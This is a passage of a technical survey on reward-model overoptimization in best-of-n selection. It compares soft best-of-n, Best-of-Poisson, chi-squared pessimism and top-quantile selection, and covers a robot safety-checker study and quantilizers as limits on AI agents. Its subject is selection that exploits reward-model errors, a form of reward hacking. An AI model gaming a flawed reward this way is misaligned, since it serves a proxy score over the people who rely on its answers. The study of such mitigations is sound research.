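True quality rises from 0.451 at λ = 0 to a peak of 0.590 near λ = 4.5, then declines towards zero. With 64 candidates, λ = 4.5 gives almost the same value, whereas ordinary best-of-64 gives 0.035. So softening removes nearly all the damage from having too many candidates. But best-of-4 reaches 0.619 in this example, so a developer who could measure true quality would do better to draw four answers and return the highest-scoring one.

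Softening the choice gives worse answers on average when the reward model is reliable. If the model were accurate for the top 5% as well, soft best-of-64 at λ = 4.5 would average about 0.79, compared with 0.985 for ordinary best-of-64.

### Best-of-Poisson

Soft best-of-n has two settings, n and λ, and generates many candidates that go largely unused. Khalaf and colleagues propose Best-of-Poisson, which has one setting, μ. It draws a random whole number from a Poisson distribution with mean μ, adds one so that there is always at least one candidate, generates that many answers and returns the highest-scoring one. The average number of candidates is μ + 1.

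Let K be the Poisson number. The selected percentile is at most u when the guaranteed candidate and all K others are at most u. This has probability

$$u\,\mathbb{E}[u^{K}] = u\,e^{-\mu(1-u)},$$

and differentiating gives the density

$$(1+\mu u)\,e^{\mu(u-1)} .$$

This is the exponential curve of a tilted policy multiplied by the slowly changing factor 1 + μu. Khalaf and colleagues calculated that, for uniformly distributed scores, Best-of-Poisson uses at most 0.007 nats more KL divergence than a tilted policy with the same average percentile.

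The following comparison uses the rank example. All three methods have the same average proxy percentile, so any difference in true quality comes from the shape of the distribution.

| Method | Setting | Mean percentile | KL divergence | Chance of a worthless top-5% answer | True quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soft best-of-n, very large n | λ = 4.8 | 0.800 | 0.617 | 21.5% | 0.590 |
| Best-of-Poisson | μ = 3.67 | 0.800 | 0.617 | 20.9% | 0.596 |
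| Best-of-n | n = 4 | 0.800 | 0.636 | 18.5% | 0.619 |

Best-of-n uses KL divergence least efficiently but gives the best answers. The tilted policy reaches a given average percentile with as little divergence as possible by spreading its probability towards both ends of the scale. It picks more low-scoring answers than best-of-4, but also more answers from the very top, where this reward model is wrong. The optimality theorem concerns the proxy score, so a policy can satisfy it without being optimal for true quality. A different pattern of reward-model errors could reverse the order of the methods.

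The excess for best-of-4 is only 0.02 nats, so there was little to gain in efficiency either. Best-of-Poisson uses much less compute than soft best-of-n, because it produces nearly the same distribution with fewer than five candidates on average.

However, the method doesn't prevent overoptimization by itself, so a developer has to choose μ as carefully as n in best-of-n. A larger μ means more candidates, and the method still picks the highest-scoring one, as best-of-n does. In the rank example, true quality peaks at 0.596 near μ = 3.5 and falls to 0.038 at μ = 63, where the method draws 64 candidates on average.

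### When λ is large enough

A small increase in λ moves probability from candidates below the current average percentile to candidates above it. Differentiating the selection probabilities gives

$$\frac{dp_i}{d\lambda} = p_i\Big(u_i-\sum_j p_j u_j\Big).$$

Multiplying each side by candidate i's true quality and summing over the candidates gives the covariance between true quality and proxy percentile under the selection probabilities. At the best λ, if it is neither zero nor infinite, this covariance averages to zero over many sets of candidates. A higher score then no longer predicts a better answer among the candidates the method is likely to pick. SLOP fits weights to several scorers by gradient ascent, and the gradient Wang and colleagues derived for it is the same kind of covariance.

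In the five-answer example, the covariance is already negative at λ = 0, so any weight on model 1's scores makes the expected answer worse. In the rank example with very many candidates, the covariance is positive below λ = 4.5 and negative above it. Below 4.5, the gains among ordinary answers outweigh the losses in the top 5%.

Khalaf and colleagues extend HedgeTune, their calibration procedure, to solve this equation for λ. Their main text gives a shortened condition that uses the covariance over selected answers pooled from all candidate sets. Their proof instead takes the covariance within each set and then averages, and only this version is exact for finite n. They also warn that soft best-of-n falls outside their single-peak theorem and that simple estimates of its density made the calculation numerically unstable.

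A plain search over λ avoids these difficulties. For each stored set of candidates with true scores, a developer can compute the expected true quality $\sum_i p_i q_i$ exactly at every λ of interest, without sampling, and then average over prompts.

### Tests with known errors and with trained reward models

Khalaf and colleagues tested the method first on their 60,000 summaries of one Reddit post, where they had reversed the scores at the top of the ranking. They varied the size of the reversed part from the top 20% to the top 5%, and n from 1 to 1,000. They measured the chance that the selected summary's true score exceeded a random summary's by at least 10%. Even with only the top 5% reversed, soft best-of-n with the best λ did about 10% better than ordinary best-of-n from roughly n = 50 onwards.

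This gain is relative to best-of-n with the same number of candidates. With 50 candidates, at least one summary will usually come from the reversed 5%, so ordinary best-of-n with fewer candidates might have recovered much of the loss.

Khalaf and colleagues' second test used errors that arose in training, with the same model sizes and gold reward model as Coste and colleagues' main experiment. Each proxy scored 12,600 answers to each of 800 prompts, and every run was repeated with four random seeds.

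Overoptimization was stronger when 25% of the training labels were wrong and when there was less training data. Where it occurred, soft best-of-n with a well-chosen λ reached the same peak gold score as best-of-n and Best-of-Poisson, then stayed almost level as n grew. Best-of-n with a well-chosen n would therefore have matched it. In some runs the gold score instead stayed flat or fell up to moderate n and then rose suddenly at large n, so a developer who stopped early would have missed the gain. The paper gives these results only as curves.

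### Regret bounds and a test of harmlessness

Aminian and colleagues looked for conditions under which softening gives a better guarantee than best-of-n. Their comparator for regret is a policy that always returns the best answer. Both rewards are percentiles. The bound has three terms:

$$\sqrt{\varepsilon_\lambda}\,\big(\sqrt{C_p}+\sqrt{C_t}\big) \;+\; \sqrt{2\ln\!\Big(1+\frac{C_p-1}{n}\Big)} \;+\; \frac{\ln C_t}{\lambda}.$$

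If the reference model produces a top answer by the proxy score 5% of the time, $C_p$ is 1/0.05 = 20, and $C_t$ is the same quantity for true quality. The measure of error is

$$\varepsilon_\lambda = \frac{1}{\lambda}\ln\mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}\!\big[e^{\lambda(q-r)^2}\big],$$

where q is true quality and r the proxy score. At λ = 0 this is the mean squared error. As λ grows it gives more weight to the worst errors, and in the limit it is the largest squared error on any answer.

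A higher λ therefore raises the first term and lowers the third, which is the loss from not always taking the top candidate. The bound for best-of-n has no third term, but its first term uses the largest error. Softening has the smaller bound if, at some λ, its first term is lower than best-of-n's by more than the third term adds. This requires the largest error to be sufficiently larger than the typical error. With a perfect reward model, best-of-n has the smaller bound.

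The upper bounds on regret are too loose to predict which method will do better. In one of the paper's numerical examples, with 256 candidates, $C_p = C_t = 20$, and a reward model that is wrong about 5% of answers, the bounds are about 9.3 for best-of-n and 5.2 for soft best-of-n at its best λ (near 1.9). But true quality lies between 0 and 1, so regret can't exceed 1. The paper also proves lower bounds on regret, but in its examples with reward-model error, the lower bound for best-of-n is negative and so doesn't rule out any possible regret.

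Aminian and colleagues compared a strong reward model with a weak one. Olmo-2 1B, a small open model, wrote up to 256 answers to adversarial prompts, and GPT-4o judged how harmless the selected answers were. With ArmoRM, a strong reward model of 8 billion parameters, the normalized scores ranged from about 0.50 to 0.85. With the weaker Beaver 7B, harmlessness fell at large n under best-of-n, and softening reduced this decline. But all the scores with Beaver were between roughly 0.48 and 0.52, so using a better reward model improved harmlessness far more than choosing the best λ.

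The judge's instructions also defined scores from 0 to 2 but then asked for 1, 2 or 3. A difference of a few hundredths is therefore weak evidence. Aminian and colleagues found λ by searching over a range of values. In the same setup, Huang and colleagues' algorithm, InferenceTimePessimism, performed about as well as soft best-of-n but required an additional parameter and more computation.

### Robots that check their actions in a simulator

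Softening can also be useful when the scorer is a simulator and the candidates are physical actions. Khattar, Liu and colleagues (2026), who also found the winner's curse in robot control, tested this with π0.5, a model that turns camera images and instructions into robot movements. They used 60 simulated tasks in which the robot had to obey safety constraints, such as not touching a person's hand. At each decision, π0.5 proposed up to 75 short sequences of movements. A checker simulated each one for five control steps and scored it, weighting safety and progress equally. The robot carried out the selected sequence, and then the process repeated.

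They introduced one of three errors into the checker while leaving the robot's actual environment unchanged. The first added random noise with a standard deviation of 10 cm to the predicted object positions. The other two made the simulated arm respond too weakly or too strongly to commands. Each figure below comes from 600 episodes with 75 candidates per decision. "Safe completion" means the robot finished the task without breaking any constraint.

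| Error in the checker | Best-of-75: safe completion | Softened: safe completion | Best-of-75: any violation | Softened: any violation | λ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Position noise | 44.5% | 45.8% | 9.8% | 8.2% | 2 |
| Arm responds too weakly | 48.7% | 53.0% | 7.8% | 5.2% | 16 |
| Arm responds too strongly | 47.8% | 52.2% | 9.5% | 7.2% | 8 |

Without any selection, the robot completed 43.8% of episodes safely and violated a constraint in 10.3%. Under position noise, best-of-75 did hardly better than no selection, so there was almost no gain for softening to preserve. The selected actions scored an average of 0.190 with the checker but 0.020 in an accurate simulator.

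The two larger gains are less certain than they look. If episodes were independent, the standard error of such a difference would be about 2.9 points. Repeating the same tasks makes it somewhat smaller, but the table reports the best of four values of λ, chosen on the same episodes used to measure the gains, which tends to inflate them. Both softened results also exceed the 49.8% that best-of-75 achieved with a perfect checker, and avoiding the checker's errors can't easily explain that. Chance may have contributed, or some randomness in the selection may help because a five-step score is a poor guide to finishing a long task.

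The successful settings were also only slightly soft. Khattar and colleagues divided the scores by their typical spread among the candidates before applying λ. At λ = 16, a candidate that scores one spread below another is about nine million times less likely to be chosen, while one that scores a tenth of a spread below is only five times less likely. The method therefore chose at random mainly among candidates with nearly equal scores. At λ = 0.5, most of the gain disappeared.

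They next tried changing the weights on safety and progress, fitting them to accurate scores as SLOP does. On one group of human-safety tasks with the overly responsive arm, this raised safe completions from 34 to 43 out of 50 compared with softening alone, and cut episodes with a violation from 6 to 2. But they had chosen this group after seeing the results. Across all 57 tasks not used for fitting, safe completion with the overly responsive arm rose only from 52.3% to 53.9%. With the arm that responded too weakly, it fell from 54.2% to 48.8%, and violations rose from 3.2% to 5.1%. Under position noise, the fitted weight on safety was zero, and both safe completions and violations increased.

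Neither remedy removes the most dangerous errors. A robot can take an unsafe action because the expected progress outweighed a violation the checker predicted, and different weights could prevent that. It can also take one because the checker wrongly predicted it was safe. To isolate the second case under position noise, Khattar and colleagues discarded every candidate with a predicted violation and chose the remaining one with the most progress. This rule selected an unsafe action at 95 decisions with 5 candidates and at 161 decisions with 75. With more candidates, one is more likely to look both safe and productive only because the checker made an error.

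Part of this increase may arise because the count leaves out decisions at which the checker predicted no candidate to be safe. There were 268 such decisions with 5 candidates and none with 75. The two errors in the arm's response don't raise this problem, because the analysis counted the actions the robot took. As the number of candidates grew, unsafe actions that the checker had predicted to be safe rose from 17 to 50 for one error and from 16 to 42 for the other. A stricter safety filter wouldn't have stopped any of them, since the checker had predicted no violation.

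## Capping selection pressure while n grows

In ordinary best-of-n, raising n makes it more likely that a good answer is among the candidates, but it also makes selection favour high proxy scores more strongly. An answer can become up to n times as likely as under the reference model. Soft best-of-n controls this pressure through λ instead, but the limit grows exponentially with λ, so at λ = 10 an answer can still become about 22,000 times as likely.

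Two other methods use a separate parameter to set a much lower limit on selection pressure, so a developer can draw as many answers as compute allows without increasing that pressure. Huang and colleagues' InferenceTimePessimism algorithm weights each answer in proportion to how far its score exceeds a threshold. Top-quantile selection gives equal weight to all answers above a threshold.

### How InferenceTimePessimism works

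The algorithm has a strength setting β, where a smaller value means stricter selection. $R_{\max}$ is again the highest possible score.

1. Draw n answers from the reference model and score them.
2. Find the threshold τ that satisfies

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\max\!\Big(0,\ \frac{r(y_i)-\tau}{\beta}\Big)=1 .$$

3. Give each answer the weight $w(y)=\max\big(0,(r(y)-\tau)/\beta\big)$, so that answers below the threshold get no weight.
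4. Draw n fresh answers and go through them in turn. Accept each one with probability $w(y)/w_{\max}$, where $w_{\max}=(R_{\max}-\tau)/\beta$, and return the first accepted answer.
5. If no answer is accepted, return one further random draw.

Step 2 needs only a sorted list of scores. If the top k answers score above the threshold τ, then τ = (sum of their scores − nβ) / k. The correct k puts τ between the kth and (k+1)th highest scores.

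In the five-answer example with model 1's scores and β = 1, four answers score above the threshold τ, which is (10.6 − 5)/4 = 1.4. The weights are 2.0 for B, 1.5 for C, 0.9 for D, 0.6 for A and 0 for E. If 3.4 is the highest possible score, the algorithm always accepts B, accepts C 75% of the time, D 45% and A 30%, and never accepts E. With fresh draws from these five answers, it returns B 40% of the time and D, the best answer, 18% of the time. The average true quality is 0.41, compared with 0.3 for always returning B and 0.48 for a random choice. Like soft best-of-n, the algorithm uses only the proxy scores, so it can't identify an overrated answer.

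### Why the chi-squared penalty limits exploitation

The weights in step 3 come from a penalized objective. Write $w(y)=\pi(y)/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)$ for how many times likelier a policy π makes an answer. The chi-squared divergence, with the factor of one half that Huang and colleagues use, is

$$D(\pi)=\tfrac12\,\mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}\big[(w(y)-1)^2\big]=\tfrac12\,(C_\pi-1),\qquad C_\pi=\mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}\big[w(y)^2\big].$$

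$C_\pi$ is the average coverage ratio from the earlier regret bounds, applied here to the selection policy. InferenceTimePessimism approximates the policy that maximizes the average proxy score minus βD(π). Raising an answer's weight w(y) increases the average score at rate r(y) and the penalty at rate β(w(y) − 1). At the optimum, the difference between these rates is the same for every answer with positive weight, so w(y) increases linearly with the score among those answers. Under a KL penalty, the weight increases exponentially with the score instead.

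Since the weights average 1, the threshold is at most β below the average score. If scores lie between 0 and $R_{\max}$, no answer becomes more than $1+R_{\max}/\beta$ times as likely. For $R_{\max}=1$ and β = 0.05, this limit is 21, compared with $e^{20}$, or about 485 million, under a KL penalty of the same weight.

The connection to reward-model error comes from the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, which limits the average of a product by the root-mean-squares of its two factors. With q(y) for true quality and ε for the reward model's root-mean-square error on the reference model's answers,

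$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\,|r-q| = \mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}\big[w\,|r-q|\big] \;\le\; \sqrt{\mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}[w^2]}\,\sqrt{\mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}[(r-q)^2]} = \varepsilon\sqrt{C_\pi}.$$

The average error on selected answers is thus at most $\varepsilon\sqrt{C_\pi}$, however the errors are arranged. For best-of-n, $C_\pi=n^2/(2n-1)$, or roughly n/2, so this bound grows with n. In the rank example at n = 16, the bound is 0.63 and the actual overestimate is 0.55.

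The penalty stops the growth because it is proportional to $C_\pi$, while the possible exploitation grows only with the square root of $C_\pi$. Let π* be the comparator, C its coverage ratio, and J(π) the average true quality under π. Switching from true quality to the proxy costs at most ε√C for the comparator and ε√C_π for the selected policy. Because the selected policy maximizes the penalized objective, the comparator's average proxy score can exceed its own by at most β(C − C_π)/2. Adding the three parts gives

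$$J(\pi^*)-J(\pi)\;\le\;\varepsilon\sqrt{C}+\frac{\beta C}{2}+\Big(\varepsilon\sqrt{C_\pi}-\frac{\beta C_\pi}{2}\Big)\;\le\;\varepsilon\sqrt{C}+\frac{\beta C}{2}+\frac{\varepsilon^2}{2\beta}.$$

The last step holds because the bracketed expression is largest when $\sqrt{C_\pi}=\varepsilon/\beta$. Setting β = ε/√C makes the total 2ε√C. For C = 10 and ε = 0.01, the regret is at most 0.063, about a third of the 0.19 from the simplified bound for best-of-n. The 2ε√C bound is also within a constant factor of the best that any method can achieve.

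This derivation covers the ideal policy, but Huang and colleagues prove the same bound up to constants for the algorithm itself, provided n is at least of order $R_{\max}/\beta$ times a logarithm. In the example, $R_{\max}/\beta$ is 316 and the logarithm is about 10, so the guarantee requires thousands of answers, far more than the 159 derived from the simplified bound for best-of-n. Huang and colleagues also prove that some of this extra compute is unavoidable, since any method needs on the order of 1/ε draws to reach the best possible regret on every problem.

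### Why a KL penalty lacks the guarantee

The same argument fails with a KL penalty because KL divergence grows too slowly. If a policy puts much of its probability on very rare answers, $C_\pi$ becomes enormous, but the KL divergence rises only with the logarithm of their rarity. Huang and colleagues cite an earlier proof that the KL-penalized policy can fail to meet a 2ε√C-type guarantee, whatever the value of β.

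Suppose 10% of the reference model's answers are good, with true quality and score both 0.3. One answer in 10,000 has true quality 0 but scores 1, and the rest have true quality and score both 0. The reward model's root-mean-square error is then 0.01, and a comparator that returns only good answers has C = 10, as before.

At its best strength, the KL-penalized policy returns a good answer only 48% of the time, for a true quality of 0.144 and a regret of 0.156, well above 0.063. Weaker selection leaves too many ordinary answers, and stronger selection quickly shifts the probability to the worthless one. The chi-squared policy with β = ε/√C returns a good answer 98% of the time and has a true quality of 0.293. The example shows a weakness of the KL penalty but not of ordinary best-of-n, which reaches a true quality of 0.298 at n = 65.

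The KL-penalized policy is also the tilted policy that soft best-of-n approximates, which can need exponentially many candidates.

### What the guarantee does and does not cover

Huang and colleagues call their algorithm "scaling-monotonic", but true quality can still fall as n grows. For a fixed β, their theorem guarantees only a floor on true quality that holds for every sufficiently large n. They acknowledge in a footnote that true quality may start above this floor and then fall towards it.

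In the rank example, which uses percentile scores, the chi-squared policy at very large n reaches its best true quality, 0.648, near β = 0.13. At β = 0.01, its true quality is 0.38. With four candidates and β = 0.01, a version that returns the top-scoring candidate whenever it accepts none behaves almost like best-of-4, which has a true quality of 0.62. At this β, true quality therefore falls from about 0.62 to 0.38 as n grows, but stays well above the near-zero level of ordinary best-of-n.

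A fixed β prevents further damage from a larger n, but it doesn't protect against a bad choice of β. At β = 0.00125, the threshold reaches the 95th percentile, so the policy returns only worthless answers. This is consistent with the theorem, because the bound's ε²/(2β) term alone is about 19 and regret can't exceed 1.

The best β depends on C and ε, which a developer doesn't know. Huang and colleagues recommend treating β as the algorithm's only parameter and making n as large as the budget allows.

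### The experiments with InferenceTimePessimism

Huang and colleagues tested the algorithm on GSM8K, on 512 problems from MATH, and on college mathematics and chemistry questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice benchmark. They generated about 20,000 answers per question from each reference model and repeatedly drew subsets of up to 8,192. They used the same answers to find the threshold and to make the selection, and returned the top-scoring answer when the algorithm accepted none.

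On GSM8K with the weak OASST reward model, accuracy under best-of-n first rose with n and then fell. With a well-chosen β, accuracy under InferenceTimePessimism kept rising or stayed level. The table shows the change in GSM8K accuracy relative to the reference model, using the best β and n = 8,192.

| Reference model | OASST: InferenceTimePessimism | OASST: best-of-n | ARMO-RM: InferenceTimePessimism | ARMO-RM: best-of-n |
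|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3-Mini | +0.9% | −5.6% | +12.4% | +13.1% |
| Phi-3-Small | +0.3% | −3.1% | +4.8% | +5.9% |
| Mistral-7B | +4.2% | −12.1% | +53.2% | +63.7% |
| Llama-3-3B | +5.2% | −4.4% | +29.7% | +30.5% |

With OASST, InferenceTimePessimism prevented a loss in every row, but so would setting n = 1, which by definition gives a change of zero. The algorithm's advantage over best-of-n at its best n is therefore at most 0.3% to 5.2%. With ARMO-RM, a much better reward model, ordinary best-of-8192 did better than the algorithm in every row.

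The other tasks follow a similar pattern. InferenceTimePessimism had the higher accuracy in 28 of the 44 combinations of task, reference model and reward model, best-of-8192 had it in 15, and they tied in one. InferenceTimePessimism was ahead in 20 of 22 cases with the two weaker reward models, OASST and Gemma-RM, but in only 8 of 22 with the two stronger ones, Llama-RM and ARMO-RM. Many differences are smaller than their standard errors, which are often 5 to 10 points on MMLU because there are so few questions.

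Huang and colleagues report that best-of-n with a well-chosen n performed about as well as their algorithm. They attribute this to the right-or-wrong tasks, where their theory predicts that a well-chosen n is close to optimal. Their one test with graded answers used 128 open-ended AlpacaEval prompts, with GPT-4o-mini as the judge. The results were too noisy to separate the two methods, so the setting where the theory predicts an advantage for their algorithm remains largely untested.

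Huang and colleagues also varied β for Mistral-7B. Many values reduced the decline, but eliminating it usually required tuning. Small values produced a dip at small n, which they attribute to the fallback to best-of-n. That fallback also makes the 10-point deficit with Mistral-7B and ARMO-RM surprising. As β approaches zero, this version becomes ordinary best-of-n, so a search over β should have found a setting nearly as good as best-of-n. The search probably didn't include small enough values.

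### Top-quantile selection

Sriraman and Block propose a simpler way to separate n from selection pressure. Their rule draws n answers, keeps the best-scoring n/M (rounded up), and returns one of these at random. With n = 64 and M = 4, it picks uniformly among the top 16. The rule doesn't require solving for a threshold or an acceptance step, and it adds negligible computation to best-of-n. It returns a random answer when M = 1 and is ordinary best-of-n when n is no larger than M.

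The rule makes no answer more than M times as likely as under $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$. To see why, let k be the number of answers it keeps. A particular answer y appears among the n draws $n\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)$ times on average, and the rule returns each appearance with probability at most 1/k. The chance of returning y is therefore at most $(n/k)\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)$. Since k is at least n/M, n/k is at most M.

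If a policy can give each answer at most M times its probability under the reference model, it maximizes the expected proxy score by sampling from the top 1/M of the reference model's distribution, ranked by proxy score. This policy gives the highest-scoring answers M times their reference probability until the total reaches 1. Sriraman and Block derive it by penalizing probability above the limit with weight $R_{\max}$. Moving probability to a better-scoring answer raises the expected score by at most $R_{\max}$ per unit, so exceeding the limit never improves the penalized objective.

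In the rank example with a very large n and M up to 20, true quality under this rule is

$$1-\frac{1}{2M}-0.04875\,M .$$

The average quality of the top 1/M answers peaks at 0.688 near M = 3.2. It is 0.68 at M = 4 and 0.19 at M = 16, and it falls to 0 at M = 20, where the top 1/M consists entirely of worthless answers. A poorly chosen M can therefore fail as completely as a poorly chosen n, and sampling more candidates does not fix it.

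With M fixed at 4, true quality rises from 0.619 at n = 4, where the rule is the same as best-of-4, to 0.658 at n = 16 and 0.674 at n = 64. The gains soon shrink, so a developer has little reason to make n more than several times M.

The next table compares capped selection with two earlier methods on the rank example. All four have an average proxy percentile of 0.800, and all except best-of-n use a very large n.

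| Method | Setting | Largest increase in an answer's probability | KL divergence | Chance of a worthless answer | True quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soft best-of-n | λ = 4.8 | 4.8 times | 0.617 | 21.5% | 0.590 |
| Best-of-n | n = 4 | 4 times | 0.636 | 18.5% | 0.619 |
| Chi-squared | β = 0.18 | 3.3 times | 0.704 | 16.0% | 0.644 |
| Top-quantile | M = 2.5 | 2.5 times | 0.916 | 12.5% | 0.678 |

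True quality rises with KL divergence in this comparison, so the method that moves furthest from the reference model gives the best answers. The reward model's errors are at the very top of the score range here, and top-quantile selection has an advantage because it puts the least probability there. If the errors were just below the top, a method that concentrated on the very highest scores would do better.

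To choose M, a developer can reuse the labelled answers that HedgeTune needs. For each prompt, the developer estimates the true quality at a given M by averaging the true quality of the highest-scoring 1/M of the labelled answers. With 10,000 labelled answers, the average covers 2,500 answers when M = 4.

### The win-rate bound

For win rate against the reference model, Sriraman and Block prove that the regret of top-quantile selection is at most of the order of

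$$\mathcal{E}_M + M\,\varepsilon_{\mathrm{pw}} + \frac{1}{n},$$

where $\varepsilon_{\mathrm{pw}}$ is again the share of pairs that the reward model misorders, and $\mathcal{E}_M$ the probability by which the comparator exceeds M times the reference model. In their bound for best-of-n, the error term grows with n. Here it depends on M, and n appears only in a term that shrinks.

The proof starts, as it did for best-of-n, by trimming the comparator's probabilities to at most M times the reference model's. Under the proxy's ordering, no trimmed comparator can beat the ideal top-quantile policy, which wins a share $1-1/(2M)$ of comparisons. With n actual candidates, the rule loses at most 1/n of this share. Switching from the proxy's ordering to the true one then adds a loss of at most $M\varepsilon_{\mathrm{pw}}$, because no answer is more than M times as likely as under the reference model.

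The bound weakens when the opponent is an outside model that gives some answers up to L times as often as the reference model does. The first two terms grow by a factor of L, and 1/n becomes $\sqrt{M/n}$. An outside opponent's answers may cluster near the cutoff between kept and discarded answers, so a small sampling error in the cutoff can change the win rate considerably.

Sriraman and Block also prove that the chi-squared rule can do much worse on win rate than the ideal top-quantile policy. For any factor c, there are problems on which the rule's regret with the best β is at least c times the policy's regret with the best M.

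An invented example shows one way this can happen. Suppose the reward model gives a score of 0 to the 89% of answers that are ordinary, 0.01 to the 10% that are good, and 1 to the 1% that are bad. It misorders only about 2% of pairs. Top-quantile selection with M = 9 returns a good answer 90% of the time and wins 86% of comparisons with the reference model, while best-of-17 wins 73%.

The chi-squared rule weights answers by their scores. With the threshold at 0, the good answers together get a weight proportional to 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.001, and the bad ones get 0.01 × 1 = 0.01, so the rule returns a bad answer ten times as often as a good one. It wins fewer than 50% of comparisons at every β, and not selecting at all would do better. Replacing the scores with percentiles would raise its win rate almost to that of top-quantile selection in this example, because the bad answers' scores would no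 longer be a hundred times higher than the good ones'.

Sriraman and Block report no experiments with language models. They expect ordinary best-of-n to remain dominant where developers don't need stability at large n, because their rule performs similarly there and still requires tuning M.

### The link to quantilizers

Top-quantile selection has the same form as the quantilizer, which Jessica Taylor proposed in a 2016 workshop paper as a way to limit AI agents. A quantilizer starts from a base distribution over actions, such as the actions a person might take. It ranks the actions by expected utility and draws one at random from the best fraction q of that distribution. The ideal top-quantile policy is a quantilizer with the reference model as its base distribution, the proxy score as its utility, and q = 1/M.

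Taylor was concerned about utility functions that leave out something important. MIRI's *New paper* (2015), which announced her work, gives the example of an agent told to make money on the stock market, with no regard for whether it accidentally causes a crash. An agent that maximizes utility may choose an extreme action that no person would take. A quantilizer rarely chooses an action that is very rare in the base distribution, however high its utility.

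The protection follows directly from the cap. Let h(y) be any harm that an answer causes, as long as it is never negative. Then

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[h] = \mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}[w\,h] \;\le\; M\,\mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}[h].$$

If the reference model's answers cause an average harm of 0.001, selection with M = 16 causes an average harm of at most 0.016. The developer doesn't need to know what the harm is or which answers cause it. Only a capped policy offers this protection, because if a policy made some answer more than M times as likely, and that answer were the only harmful one, the policy's expected harm would exceed the limit.

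Best-of-n has the same bound with n in place of M, so top-quantile selection is safer only when n is larger than M.

The rank example is the worst case for this bound. Suppose an answer's true quality is its proxy percentile minus some harm, and the harm averages h over the reference model's answers. A quantilizer's expected true quality is then at least $1-1/(2M)-hM$. In the rank example, h is 0.04875 and all the harm lies in the top 5%, so the earlier formula equals this lower limit. Setting $M=1/\sqrt{2h}$ gives the highest guaranteed value, $1-\sqrt{2h}$. Once h reaches one half, the best M is 1, and the safest policy is to sample from the reference model without selection.

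Critics have raised several objections to quantilizers, and most of them also apply to selecting answers:

- The protection is only relative to the base distribution. If the reference model gives a disastrous answer once in ten million draws, M = 16 could raise the expected number of disasters over a million prompts from 0.1 to 1.6.
- The cap limits good answers as much as bad ones. *explained simply quantilizers*, an introduction on the forum LessWrong, describes this as trading some capability for greater safety. An excellent answer that the reference model writes once in a million attempts appears at most M times in a million.
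- An action can be harmful without being extreme. If most of the plans that achieve a goal cause harm, a random choice among the best plans will usually cause harm too. The rank example with M = 20 has the same problem, since every answer in the top 5% is worthless.

The last objection is more serious for an agent that makes long plans than for a chatbot choosing among ordinary replies, because a harmful plan can do much more damage. In both cases, the cap works well only if harmful options are so rare in the base distribution that their total probability is still small when multiplied by M.

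### The charge of over-caution

Yu and colleagues argue that Huang and colleagues' algorithm is overly conservative in practice. It penalizes all unusual answers equally, they say, whether or not the reward model is likely to have misjudged them, and so rejects better answers that are only slightly unusual. Block co-wrote this paper and the two that propose capped selection.

The argument is right about the mechanism. The chi-squared and top-quantile rules set an answer's weight from its proxy score alone, so an ordinary answer and a strange one with the same score get the same weight. Caution, Yu and colleagues' own method, also uses the reward model's internal features and can treat the two differently. But the capped rules limit how much selection can favour any answer, and they don't specifically penalise unusual ones.

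When the reward model is reliable, this limit can greatly reduce the quality of the selected response. If the reward model in the rank example were also right about the top 5%, top-quantile selection with M = 4 would reach a true quality of 0.875, compared with 0.985 for ordinary best-of-64. The GSM8K results with ARMO-RM and Mistral-7B also suggest such a loss, although a wider search over β might have removed it. Huang and colleagues write that their algorithm may be too conservative when the reward model already gives bad answers low scores. On the one GSM8K problem they examined in detail, ARMO-RM's highest score for an incorrect answer was below its highest score for a correct one, so best-of-n with a large enough n would always succeed. The early plateau that Hsu and colleagues observed under strong pessimism is further evidence that limiting selection pressure can be too conservative.

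With weak reward models, however, the algorithm avoided large losses, and with OASST it never did worse than best-of-8192. A developer can also make it less conservative by lowering β or raising M when the reward model is more reliable, but needs true scores to know when that is the case.

It is also unclear how much better caution is than InferenceTimePessimism, because Yu and colleagues' main experiments don't compare them directly. On GSM8K, caution beats best-of-n at its best n by 3.3 points, which is more than most of the gains Huang and colleagues could claim over a well-chosen n. But the two papers used different prompts and measured accuracy differently, so these figures aren't directly comparable. Sriraman and Block concede that their rule may be too conservative as well, because its guarantee must hold for every possible arrangement of errors. They suggest that the structure of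 learned representations could help, and caution already uses one such representation, the reward model's inner features.

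## Rescaling rewards and training for best-of-n

Replacing scores with percentiles would have largely fixed the chi-squared rule's failure in the earlier win-rate example, but it doesn't change what ordinary best-of-n selects. If a function m is strictly increasing, the candidate with the highest r(y) also has the highest m(r(y)), so best-of-n returns the same answer. This holds at every n, so the turning point doesn't move either. The function can differ between prompts, as long as all answers to a given prompt share the same one.

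Rescaling matters only when a method uses more than the order of one prompt's candidates:

| Use of the scores | Effect of a strictly increasing rescaling |
|---|---|
| Best-of-n, Best-of-Poisson, top-quantile selection | None |
| Lowest score of an ensemble | None if every member gets the same rescaling |
| Soft best-of-n, InferenceTimePessimism | Changes the selection probabilities |
| Sum of several rewards, or of a reward and a penalty | Can change the winner |
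| One score threshold for all prompts | Changes which answers pass if prompts get different rescalings |
| Reward for training a language model | Changes the trained model |

Capping the scores is not a strictly increasing transformation, because it makes all scores above the cap equal. If best-of-n breaks ties at random and n is very large, a cap at the 75th percentile makes it choose uniformly from the top quarter. This is top-quantile selection with M = 4, which gave a true quality of 0.68 in the rank example.

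### Percentile calibration

Balashankar, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *InfAlign*, estimate an answer's percentile by drawing K answers $z_1,\dots,z_K$ to the same prompt from the reference model and counting how many it beats, with a tie counting as half:

$$\hat u(y)=\frac{1}{K}\sum_{i=1}^{K}\Big(\mathbf{1}[r(y)>r(z_i)]+\tfrac12\,\mathbf{1}[r(y)=r(z_i)]\Big).$$

Unlike raw scores, percentiles put all prompts on one scale. When Balashankar and colleagues plotted scores against ranks for 100 answers to each of ten prompts, the relation differed widely between prompts. They call this miscalibration, but a reward model can be miscalibrated in this sense and still order every prompt's answers perfectly.

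The estimate needs many samples to be accurate. With probability at least 1 − δ, no answer's estimated percentile is off by more than

$$\sqrt{\frac{\ln(2/\delta)}{2K}} .$$

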